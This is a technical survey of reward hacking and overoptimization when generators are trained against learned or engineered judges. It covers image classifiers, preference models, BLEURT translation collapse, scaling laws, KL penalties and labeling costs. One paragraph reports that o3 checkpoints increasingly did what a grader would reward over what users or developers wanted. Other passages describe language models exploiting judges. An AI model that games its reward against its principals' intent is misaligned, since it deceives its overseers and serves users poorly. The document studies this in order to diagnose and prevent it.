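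A stronger judge can't make up for a criterion that the rubric leaves out. A rubric might reward covering every relevant fact without penalizing irrelevant or false additions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a strong judge. When a panel of AI judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same kind preferred the original on 78.4 percent. No people took part in this comparison, but it shows how much a judgment based on a readable list can differ from an overall judgment.

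Developers can repair a rubric by editing its text, but repairing a reward model by editing its weights is much harder. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

### Training against a judge to find its faults

Another way to inspect a judge is to train a generator on its score and look at the results. Clark and colleagues did this with a standard image classifier. They prompted an image generator for a mouse but rewarded it according to the probability the classifier gave to "cat". They trained it by reward backpropagation until the classifier labeled its pictures as cats. The animals were still shaped like mice but had cat-like textures. Prompts for bears and dogs gave similar results.

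The team concluded that the classifier relies heavily on texture. The pictures show that cat-like texture can be enough to change the label, but not that the classifier ignores shape. The generator began by drawing mice, and changing the fur may have been the easiest way to raise the score. A fairer test would also include pictures with a cat's shape and a mouse's fur. The conclusion is still plausible, because the team cites earlier research that found the same bias in classifiers of this kind.

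Clark and colleagues argue that faster optimization helps designers sooner find, and then fix, the gaps between a reward and what they want. Training on the preference model HPSv2, for instance, made pictures more colorful but less photorealistic. Models trained on human preferences also produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A reward model's average accuracy at predicting human choices would not reveal either problem. The paper's small experiments took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips, so a designer could test several rewards in a day.

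This kind of test has an advantage over searching for extreme inputs because it finds errors that a generator reaches during training. It also doesn't require anyone to guess the fault in advance. But a clean result proves little, because another generator, or the same one trained for longer, might reach a different error. Reward backpropagation could also exploit errors in the judge's derivatives that reinforcement learning would never encounter, so the test is most informative when it uses the same method as the final training.

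Clark and colleagues' evidence supports only the diagnostic half of the claim, because they didn't repair a reward and show that the new version worked better. Some systems described earlier do include this repair step. Mao and colleagues retrained PickScore when its scores showed signs of reward hacking, and ByteDance alternated between training Seedance's generator and updating its reward models.

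The approach also depends on people noticing the fault. Anyone can see that a mouse has a cat's fur, but a language model trained against a judge might learn to make false statements that sound convincing. Faster optimization would produce more of these statements without making them easier to spot.

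## Whether access to gradients makes a judge easier to exploit

Fooling an image classifier is much easier with a copy of its weights. With the weights, an attacker can compute how the classifier's output depends on each pixel, then change every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Without them, the attacker has to try changes and observe the output. Reward backpropagation uses a judge's gradients in a similar way, so it might find the judge's errors faster than reinforcement learning does.

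A simple calculation shows how large the advantage of having gradients could be. Suppose that moving any of the 196,608 values in a small color image by 0.01 changes a reward model's score by 0.00001, up for some values and down for others. Someone who knows the derivatives can move every value in the direction that raises the score, for a total gain of 1.97. Few people would notice the change, but by the Bradley-Terry formula the model would predict that 88 percent of people prefer the altered image. Moving every value by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.004, so a few sampled scores would hardly reveal this weakness.

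Training changes a generator's weights, not the pixels directly, so the generator may be unable to produce such a precise pattern. The two kinds of gradient estimate also agree on average when the reward is smooth, so reinforcement learning with enough samples would move towards the same errors. If access to gradients does make a judge easier to exploit, it is therefore mostly because training finds errors faster and can pick up fine patterns that sampling noise hides.

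### The comparison behind the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues, the Pinterest-led team that trained Stable Diffusion 2 to show more varied skin tones, hypothesized in 2024 that access to gradients makes a judge easier to exploit. They had compared five training methods, using ImageReward as the reward and 1.5 million prompts from real users. Their own method was a large-scale version of DDPO. Two others, ReFL and DRaFT, used the reward model's gradient. The remaining two were reward-weighted regression, which here trained only on the original model's images, and RAFT, which trains on the best images from the latest model. RAFT diverged, and the team trained the other four until their rewards stopped rising.

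Human raters then compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. Each comparison paired an image from the reinforcement learning model with one that another model made from the same starting noise.

| Method | Uses the derivative? | ImageReward, same prompt source | ImageReward, different prompts | Aesthetic score, same prompt source | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
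| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 0.731 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted regression | No | 0.438 | 0.624 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 0.632 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 0.832 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 0.504 | 5.881 | 5 |
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.170 | 0.414 | 5.783 | – |

ReFL had by far the highest reward but ranked fourth in human evaluation. Its pictures were overloaded with detail and contained high-frequency noise, the kind of flaw the calculation above would predict. Its reward lead over reinforcement learning also shrank from 0.445 to 0.101 on the different prompts, which means much of the extra reward didn't carry over.

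This result alone doesn't show that using the derivative made the pictures worse, because ReFL had also pushed the reward much higher. Reinforcement learning might have produced equally bad pictures at a reward of 1.290. DRaFT is a more informative comparison because it finished with almost the same reward as reinforcement learning. People still ranked it lower, so a higher reward can't be the whole explanation.

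The reinforcement learning method also trained on the original diffusion loss, using 12 million real images, but DRaFT did not. When the team removed this loss from the reinforcement learning method, the pictures became grainy and less realistic, so its absence could explain DRaFT's low rank. ReFL did train on such a loss, so a missing loss can't explain its noise, but its higher reward might. Each gradient method may therefore have ranked low for a different reason other than its access to gradients.

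The damage may also depend on which denoising steps receive the gradient. This version of DRaFT trained only the last step, and ReFL stopped at one of the last ten of its 40 steps. The reinforcement learning method trained five steps chosen at random from all 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that late steps mostly control fine detail, so methods that train mainly those steps may be especially likely to produce too much of it.

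The team didn't compare the models at equal distances from the starting model or stop ReFL when it reached 0.845. Distance may matter a lot, since reward-weighted regression outranked DRaFT with about half the reward, and it learned only from the original model's images, which limited how far it could drift. But raters never compared the methods below first place directly with one another, so their order is less certain.

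The AlignProp experiments suggest the opposite, since people preferred reward backpropagation to DDPO. In both cases, the researchers' own method won. It is plausible that access to gradients makes a judge easier to exploit, but these results don't establish it.

### What reinforcement learning exploits without gradients

Reinforcement learning can also produce flawed images with high scores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards: the preference model HPS, an object detector, a language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

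The rewards had different side effects. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and most quality measures collapsed soon after 1,200 updates. The detector and the prompt checker led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. But every reward produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, the team collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as having artifacts and the other as clean. They then checked which image each judge scored higher.

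| Judge | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt checker | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did only slightly better than chance, and the aesthetic score did worse. The detector usually gave both images the same score, which is reasonable for a tool that only looks for the requested objects. A generator can exploit a weakness this large without gradients, because the judge's scores barely penalize malformed objects.

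The artifacts don't prove that reinforcement learning made the images worse overall. GPT-4o rated the realism of images from the smaller Janus-Pro model at 0.36 before training and 0.41 to 0.48 afterwards, depending on the reward. With the larger model, training on HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, but training on the prompt checker raised it to 0.58. So in some runs, the rewards merely failed to remove a weakness the generator already had.

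Training can also make images less varied, whether or not it uses the judge's gradients. When Clark and colleagues used gradients from an aesthetic score to train on 45 animal prompts, the images improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. Flow-GRPO, which doesn't use the judge's gradients, also produced less varied pictures when trained without a KL penalty.

A fairer way to compare methods is to stop each at the same reward and then measure everything else. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods this way, none of which backpropagates through the reward model. Each method trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 until its aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0.

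| Method | Aesthetic score | FID (lower is better) | Variety between images (LPIPS) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95 | 0.601 | 0.897 |
| DPOK, which adds a KL penalty | 5.96 | 63 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 101 | 0.517 | 0.676 |
| The team's own method, SGPO | 5.97 | 49 | 0.653 | 0.998 |

The table shows four of the seven. FID, which compares two collections of images, varied by a factor of two even though the aesthetic scores were nearly equal. SGPO uses the aesthetic reward only in the middle of denoising. It encourages early steps to move away from noise quickly and keeps late steps close to the original model's output. Yan and colleagues argue that rewarding every step for the final score encourages shortcuts.

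These differences are large even though none of the methods used the judge's gradient. Two versions of reinforcement learning can reach the same score with images of different quality, so a similar difference between DRaFT and reinforcement learning would not by itself show that gradients are the cause. A test of the gradient hypothesis would have to add DRaFT or ReFL to a comparison like this, give every method the same anchor and ask people to judge the results.

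### Attacks on engineered objectives

Engineered objectives have exploitable errors too. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen showed in *E-LPIPS* (2019) that an attacker can alter images so that LPIPS's similarity ratings sharply contradict what people see. They made the measure much more robust by averaging it over many random transformations of the images, such as small shifts and rescaling.

Some errors are visible without an attack. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues, 2022) tested the method LPIPS uses, which compares classifier features position by position. The test moved a detailed region across an otherwise plain image and checked whether the method rated the shifted image as closer to the original than a solid color or random pixels. The method failed on all five test images with each of three classifiers. Averaging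 the features over all positions fixed this, but made the measure more prone to errors caused by colored stains. The same classifiers had little trouble matching black-and-white patterns to their color-inverted versions, which squared pixel error treats as completely different.

Training a generator on a feature loss resembles a deliberate attack on that loss, since backpropagation follows the classifier's derivatives to lower the measured distance. Sjögren and colleagues consider deliberate attacks on these measures rarely a problem outside malicious use. In training, the original image usually limits the damage. An exact copy has a distance of zero, the best possible value, so a network that can recover the original gains nothing by exploiting the measure. This protection is weaker when the input leaves many possibilities open, because the network can't reach zero and may settle for whichever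 error the measure underestimates. A reward model without a reference image has no such endpoint, so an image's score can keep rising after the image has stopped improving.

Netflix's video quality measure VMAF can be inflated with ordinary contrast settings, without using its derivatives. VMAF compares a processed video with its source, using several designed measures and weights fitted to viewers' ratings, and its score can rise when processing enhances the video. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) found color and contrast adjustments that raised VMAF while barely lowering SSIM. A company could use them to make its video compression look better in a comparison without preserving the source more accurately. Netflix later added a version that discounts gains from enhancement.

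### How far a language model can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the reward model becomes unreliable. They used a fixed reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

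They measured distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β ln d).

For choosing the best of n samples, it followed

R(d) = d · (α − βd).

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake that gain. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. The table shows the reinforcement learning formula with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4.

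| KL divergence | d | Change in the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

The gold score peaks where the slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero. This gives d = e^(α/β − 1), or a divergence of about 20 here. Past a divergence of 148, the gold model would score the trained model below the untrained one. Small improvements in the proxy can help a lot. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to a divergence of about 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 3.09. In the experiments, α and β changed smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger.

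Neither method used the proxy's derivative with respect to the text, and choosing the best of n samples doesn't change the generator's weights, yet both led to overoptimization. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, although they covered different distances to reach a given score. This suggests that how strongly a method optimizes the proxy matters more than which method is used, but the experiment didn't include reward backpropagation.

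Larger language models started out better and gained less from training than smaller ones, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. In this setting, the penalty seemed mainly to limit how far training moved the model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to training without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Overoptimization therefore persists without a separate reward model, because DPO can still exploit patterns in the preference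 data that only partly match quality.

These curves help only if a developer can estimate the peak before passing it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a formula for its effect. It also criticizes later research for often taking the reward model as given, even though a developer needs to know how much divergence a particular set of preferences can support.

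*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reports a case of overoptimization in machine translation. BLEURT is a neural network, fitted to human ratings, that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference. The researchers trained translation systems on it with minimum risk training, which samples translations and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some systems learned to produce a single sentence that BLEURT scored highly whatever the source text was. Using a reference did not prevent this, because BLEURT's learned comparison had an error that the systems could exploit with the same sentence every time. The researchers traced such failures partly to biases in the training data, and got better translations by adding a token-level constraint.

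Unlike image generators, language models may also be able to learn about a judge by reasoning about what it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader would reward. The result comes from a single run, but it weakens the idea that withholding gradients keeps a judge's preferences hidden. A model that can read about its grader, or infer the grader's preferences from past rewards, may find loopholes without random trial and error.

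### Keeping the model close to where it started

Many remedies limit how far training moves the generator. The usual choice is a KL penalty, but Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that it mainly slowed reward hacking. At similar rewards, runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar flaws. This agrees with what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for language models.

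Liang and colleagues' conclusion is harder to reconcile with the Flow-GRPO results, where the KL penalty protected image quality at the same GenEval accuracy. They judged the images by appearance, while Flow-GRPO used automatic quality scores. The two studies also differed in penalty strength, reward and length of training. A KL penalty can help at some stopping points, but it doesn't correct the judge, so there is little reason to expect it to work indefinitely.

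Clark and colleagues found that scaling back the LoRA weights after training worked better than a KL penalty or stopping early. A user can choose how far to scale them back by looking at a few pictures. But scaling back weakens the intended improvement along with the unwanted changes, and someone still has to notice that the pictures have gone wrong.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the KL penalty more selectively, reasoning that only images with misleadingly high scores need to be held back. To find them, they ranked each batch of images by the training reward and by two other reward models. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, an image that beats 95 percent of the batch on the training reward but only 20 and 30 percent on the others has an uncertainty of 0.70. Only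 the most uncertain images, about 10 percent of the total, receive the penalty.

The method also resets the reference model from time to time, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling an improved generator back to its old behavior. It gives good images more credit if they differ from the others in their group. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with each method.

| Training | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 (a preference score not used in training) | Variety |
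|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 81% | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept the full gain in accuracy and avoided most of the damage, although the HPSv3 score still ended slightly below its starting value. With the selective penalty, the model could also still learn new skills. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the GARDO model correctly drew ten objects 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for GRPO without a penalty and 1 percent for the original model.

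The method relies on the other reward models to detect flaws that the training reward misses. If they all give high scores to oversaturated colors, the method won't treat an oversaturated image as uncertain. Because the reference model keeps changing, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the trained model can drift from the original. The team tested runs of up to 2,000 steps, so the results don't show whether a much longer run would still avoid exploiting the reward.

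GARDO also reports a smaller fix, which is to stop dividing GRPO's advantages by the group's standard deviation. This helps, but not nearly enough. In the GenEval experiment, it raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 and lowered accuracy by only one point.

### Adding judges

Several judges are harder to exploit than one if they make different mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced images with the requested objects but missing or simplified backgrounds. Adding the preference model HPS restored richer scenes. But combining the two only delayed the shortcuts. The model could still come to rely on them in a long enough run, and the team recommends stopping training early in addition to combining judges.

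Extra rewards can also slow progress on the original goal. With GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.96 when trained on that reward alone, but only 0.77 after the same number of iterations when HPS and a measure of how well images match their prompts were added. The drop was smaller, from 0.98 to 0.92, with Liang and colleagues' method, which predicts the reward from partly denoised images.

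Combining judges doesn't prevent a model from exploiting errors they all share. Hong and colleagues still got malformed objects when they combined HPS with the object detector, because neither reliably penalized them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Averaging or otherwise combining reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned with different random seeds. But the reward models all shared some errors, and language models trained on the combined score still exploited them.

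A more targeted approach is to add a judge for the specific fault. Hong and colleagues built one, called ArtifactReward, from about 200 labeled images without changing the weights of the underlying vision-language model. They first asked the model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. They then used a language model to analyze the mistakes and rewrite the question, keeping the versions that best separated flawed images from clean ones. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

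ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best existing judge. Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised the realism ratings GPT-4o gave in every configuration.

| Training reward | Realism, smaller model | Realism, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
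| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Prompt checker | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Prompt checker and ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Aesthetic ratings often fell, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 when the team added ArtifactReward to HPS for the smaller model. The team attributes the drop to less exaggerated color, which may be an improvement. The gains are large for so little labeling, but they come from an automatic judge, and a generator could eventually learn to exploit ArtifactReward too. The approach also requires developers to know which fault they want to remove.

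### Refreshing the judge

A reward model trained on old images may be unreliable on images from a newer generator. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes an attempt to update the preference model HPSv3 with 212,000 new comparisons between images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than those behind most of the original data. The developers also trained the model on unlabeled images from different generators and different stages of reinforcement learning, and gave it an input showing how far that training had progressed when it scored an image.

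The update was meant to keep the model's scores for a group of images from moving closer together as training continues and the generator's images become more alike. The standard deviation of the old model's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during one run, while the updated model's rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The developers had explicitly trained the new model to spread its scores out, so the wider spread isn't independent evidence of better judgment. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so merely stretching all the scores would change nothing.

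A human test gives better evidence. The developers trained Qwen-Image once with each reward model, using the same settings, and 12 people compared the results on 100 prompts. They preferred images from the version trained with the new reward model 77.5 percent of the time. The new reward model also used a newer base network and more human data, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from making it aware of the training stage.

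Developers can also keep retraining the judge on the generator's latest outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) warns that this can backfire. The generator's outputs become the judge's next training data, so the generator influences how the judge changes. Ordinary policy gradients ignore this influence and treat the judge as fixed.

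In their analysis, the correct objective has an additional term:

effective reward = current score + expected effect of this output on future scores.

Suppose the judge overrates long, empty answers. Once people label some of them, retraining the judge should lower the scores of similar answers. A generator optimized with this retraining in mind would gain less from writing them. One optimized only for the current score keeps producing them until they make up most of the data. A judge too simple to represent what people want may then fit this narrow data in a way that preserves or strengthens its errors. The team calls the result alignment collapse.

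They propose a penalty based on an approximation of the missing term, and report that it prevented the collapse in small simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The theory assumes that the judge's training problem has a single best solution and that the judge nearly reaches it between updates. Neither is guaranteed for a large neural network. Still, the theory points to a risk in refreshing a judge only with outputs that the current generator tends to produce. Keeping some comparisons from earlier models, and from outputs the generator now rarely produces, would make the new data less one-sided.

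## What each route costs in labels, samples and computing

Updating a judge costs money, and so does every training run that uses it. When researchers call one method more efficient than another, they may mean that it uses less of any of four resources. The first is human labels, the ratings or comparisons that people supply. The second is designer's time, which a skilled person spends writing a formula, choosing a judge or balancing several rewards. The third is scored outputs, the images, clips or answers that training has to generate and judge. The fourth is computing, which covers processor time and memory.

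A method can use less of one resource (labels, samples or computing) and more of another. The effort needed to score an output also depends on the judge. A small network can score 50,000 images with very little computing, while a person who took three seconds over each would need about 42 hours.

### How the unit changes the ranking

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to produce images that score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10. They used 45 animal names as prompts and report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. If the factor of 200 refers to scored images, as their plot suggests, DRaFT needed at most about 250, or roughly 60 updates with four images each. DDPO's developers supplied its figures themselves, rerunning the experiment because their original reward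 code had a bug, so a poor reimplementation of DDPO can't explain the gap.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that AlignProp was 25 times more data-efficient than DDPO. They also timed both methods on the same four A100 GPUs with the same batch size. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, and DDPO took about 23 hours. This target was low, since the model averaged 2.74 on the training prompts before fine-tuning, but a higher one would have favored AlignProp even more. After 100 passes through the training data, AlignProp had reached 3.30 and DDPO 2.87.

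In a large-scale experiment at Pinterest, Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prompts with 128 A100 GPUs. Their reinforcement learning method took 12.1 hours and DRaFT took 8.4, even though reinforcement learning leveled off after about 1,000 steps, compared with about 4,000 for DRaFT. Each reinforcement learning step generated 2,048 images and made five updates, while a DRaFT step used three images per GPU, or 384 in total.

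| Unit | Reinforcement learning | DRaFT | Cheaper by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 4,000 | Reinforcement learning |
| Weight updates | 5,000 | 4,000 | DRaFT |
| Images generated | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | DRaFT |
| Scores computed | 2.0 million | 4.6 million | Reinforcement learning |
| Hours on 128 GPUs | 12.1 | 8.4 | DRaFT |

The figures in the middle rows are the reported batch sizes multiplied by the approximate number of steps. The score count also assumes DRaFT scored two noisy copies of each image as well as the original, the setting Clark and colleagues used.

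The hours depend mostly on the number of images generated. Generating one takes 50 forward passes through the denoising network. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so training adds the equivalent of about 15 forward passes per image for reinforcement learning and 8 for DRaFT. By this count, reinforcement learning required about 1.5 times as much computation as DRaFT, and it took 1.44 times as long. The close match is partly luck, because the count leaves out the decoder, the reward model and the extra training on real images. Still, both methods evidently spent most of their time generating images.

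DRaFT's advantage shrank from a factor of 200 to less than 2, probably for several reasons, including the range of prompts. With 45 animals, a change of style that improves one picture's score will probably improve nearly all of them, so a few accurate gradients can improve the model a lot. With 1.5 million prompts, each batch contains only a tiny sample of them. A derivative removes much of the noise in estimating how to improve one image, but not the noise from which prompts happen to be in the batch.

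A large batch reduces the number of training steps and hours, but not necessarily the number of images needed. Averaging over 2,048 images makes the error of a noisy estimate about 45 times smaller than with one image, and 128 GPUs can generate those images in parallel. DRaFT couldn't use such large batches because it needed more memory per image.

The stopping points also differed. AlignProp timed how long each method took to reach a fixed score, while the Pinterest team trained until the reward stopped rising. A method can reach a given score quickly and still take a long time to level off. In the same experiment, ReFL reached a much higher reward than either method in only 6.9 hours, though people ranked its images below both.

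Even within one method, training with fewer updates can require more samples. Xue and colleagues generated a pool of images for each prompt and trained on the eight best and eight worst. Enlarging the pool from 16 to 256 images made training converge in fewer updates, but required generating and scoring 16 times as many images per prompt.

### Why video runs out of memory

For images, LoRA and gradient checkpointing let Prabhudesai and colleagues cut the memory for the full gradient from about a terabyte to 15 gigabytes. Checkpointing saves memory by repeating some of the computation. By the rough count above, differentiating all 50 steps this way takes the equivalent of 200 forward passes per image. Truncating the gradient to the last step takes only 52, and training doesn't have to store or recompute the earlier steps.

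With video, backpropagating through the decoder also takes a lot of memory. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) describes latents from the video model Wan of about 2.1 million numbers each. *Euphonium* (2026) gives a typical compression of eight times in height, eight in width and four in time. At that compression, the decoded clip has about 100 million pixel values, 48 times as many numbers as the latent. The decoder's internal layers produce many more, and backpropagation needs them for every frame. According to *Euphonium*, the memory required exceeds that of typical training GPUs.

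Training against a learned reward model can also take a lot of memory. *DOLLAR* (2024) measured how much HPSv2 or PickScore needs for one small video of 128 frames. Scoring the video took 5.9 gigabytes, but computing the gradient took more than 90, too much for an 80-gigabyte A100.

When Xue and colleagues introduced DanceGRPO, one of their main objections to ReFL was that differentiable reward models use memory inefficiently for video and require extensive engineering, but they gave no measurements. The figures from *DOLLAR* support them if the system has to differentiate through every frame. VADER avoids this by sampling frames and using a one-step gradient. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran their VADER experiments on two 48-gigabyte GPUs, and training took 12 hours on average. For longer videos, they also moved stored results from the GPU to ordinary computer memory. Memory limits therefore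 make reward backpropagation harder to engineer for video, but don't rule it out.

Reinforcement learning for video also takes a lot of computing. DanceGRPO used 64 H800 GPUs to train a text-to-video model and 32 to train an image-to-video model. Some models needed classifier-free guidance (combining predictions made with and without the prompt) during training, which doubled their memory use. The hardware figures for VADER and DanceGRPO aren't directly comparable because they trained different models at different resolutions.

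Newer methods score the latent directly, without decoding it. *DOLLAR* trains a network with fewer than 800,000 weights to predict the HPSv2 score from the latent, and computing its gradient takes less than 30 megabytes of memory. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model from the first eight blocks of a video generator. This model can score partly denoised latents, so during training, denoising can stop at a random step instead of finishing the clip. Training was at least 1.4 times faster than with ReFL on decoded video.

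A small network that imitates HPSv2 approximates a model that itself only approximates human judgment, and, like any learned surrogate, it may have misleading derivatives. Each latent reward model also works with only one latent format, so a generator with a different format needs a new one. *DOLLAR* can train the replacement on new HPSv2 scores without further human input, as long as HPSv2 still scores the new generator's output accurately.

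### How many human judgments the judges needed

The largest preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of judgments. For video, Liu, Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 annotated triplets for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, using clips from 12 generators. People compared the clips on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. DanceGRPO used the resulting reward model, VideoAlign. Mi and colleagues had professional annotators label about 31,000 generated clips for motion quality, then dropped the borderline cases and kept 24,000.

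| Metric, reward model or dataset | Year | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| TID2013, a test set for image metrics | 2013 | 500,000 |
| LPIPS | 2018 | 484,000 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | 176,000 ratings |
| ImageReward | 2023 | 137,000 comparisons |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs |
| VideoAlign | 2025 | 182,000 triplets, judged on three qualities |
| Mi and colleagues' motion judge | 2025 | 24,000 pass-or-fail labels |
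| HPSv3++ (new data only) | 2026 | 212,000 comparisons |

These totals count different things, and a large total doesn't guarantee wide coverage. The TID2013 judgments cover 3,000 distorted versions of 25 images. Zhang and colleagues collected about as many judgments for LPIPS, but on about 375,000 distorted patches.

A dataset's final size can also understate how much labeling it required. *HPSv3++* collected about 309,000 judgments and kept 212,000. It discarded a label when a vision-language model and the old HPSv3 both disagreed with it. This removes careless answers, but it could also remove some of the corrections the new data was meant to supply, because the goal was to improve HPSv3.

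### A worked budget

A team that collects 137,000 comparisons, as many as ImageReward used, would pay about $17,100 for labels if each comparison takes 30 seconds and annotators earn $15 an hour. At the Pinterest team's training times and $2 an hour per GPU, one run would cost about $2,200 with DRaFT and $3,100 with reinforcement learning. If the team switches to a better generator a year later and finds that the old reward model misjudges its images, a new set of comparisons of the same size would cost about $17,100 again.

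| Item | Reward backpropagation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First set of labels | $17,100 | $17,100 |
| First training run | $2,200 | $3,100 |
| New labels for the new generator | $17,100 | $17,100 |
| Second training run | $2,200 | $3,100 |
| Total | $38,600 | $40,400 |

Using the cheaper optimizer saves less than 5 percent, because both routes need the same labels. The team could also try both methods by fitting one reward model to the first set of labels and training with each. This would cost $22,400, only $2,200 more than using reinforcement learning alone.

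Computing takes a larger share of the budget if the team needs many runs. Ten runs for each set of labels would cost $22,000 with DRaFT or $31,000 with reinforcement learning, more than the labels in both cases. A team that starts with a public reward model pays nothing for labels as long as that model suits its generator, so almost its whole budget goes on computing.

New labels could cost more or less than the table assumes. Each set would cost about $25,000 if the team had to discard as many labels as *HPSv3++* did. But old labels keep some of their value. *HPSv3++* kept using the earlier comparisons during training and removed the part of any update from the new data that conflicted with them. A smaller set of new labels might therefore be enough, though its size would depend on how much the generator had changed.

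Without a reward model, the team would have to pay people about $25,600 to score the 2.0 million images from each reinforcement learning run, even at three seconds an image.

### When a handwritten loss is cheapest

An engineered loss can avoid the need for either kind of label. In restoration, a formula such as pixel error also takes very little computing. It needs no relabeling when the generator changes, because it measures distance from the original in the same way whichever network produced the repair. An engineered loss saves the most when the first formula works, as pixel error did for removing noise.

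Designers' time is the hardest to estimate because researchers rarely report it. The backflip team did report theirs. They spent two hours on a formula that worked less well than a reward learned from under an hour of human comparisons. Learned rewards also need design work. When Clark and colleagues combined three reward models, they had to weight them 10, 2 and 0.05 because the models' gradients differed so much in size. They chose the weights by trying a few settings and looking at the pictures.

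Repeated redesign can cancel the savings from a handwritten loss. If each version takes a day's work from a designer paid $60 an hour, plus a training run that costs as much as the DRaFT run, it costs about $2,700. A set of labels and one DRaFT run cost $19,300, so the handwritten loss is cheaper only if the designer succeeds within seven versions. Clark and colleagues' small experiments took 6 TPU-hours and their large ones 128. If the designer could test ideas at the smaller scale and pay for only one full run, the handwritten loss would stay cheaper for up to about 35 versions.

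But small trials can miss faults that appear only in longer training, and a formula that suits one task may fail on another. Someone also has to judge whether each version's results have improved. After many rounds, the designer has made a large number of these judgments without recording them in a form that could train a reward model.
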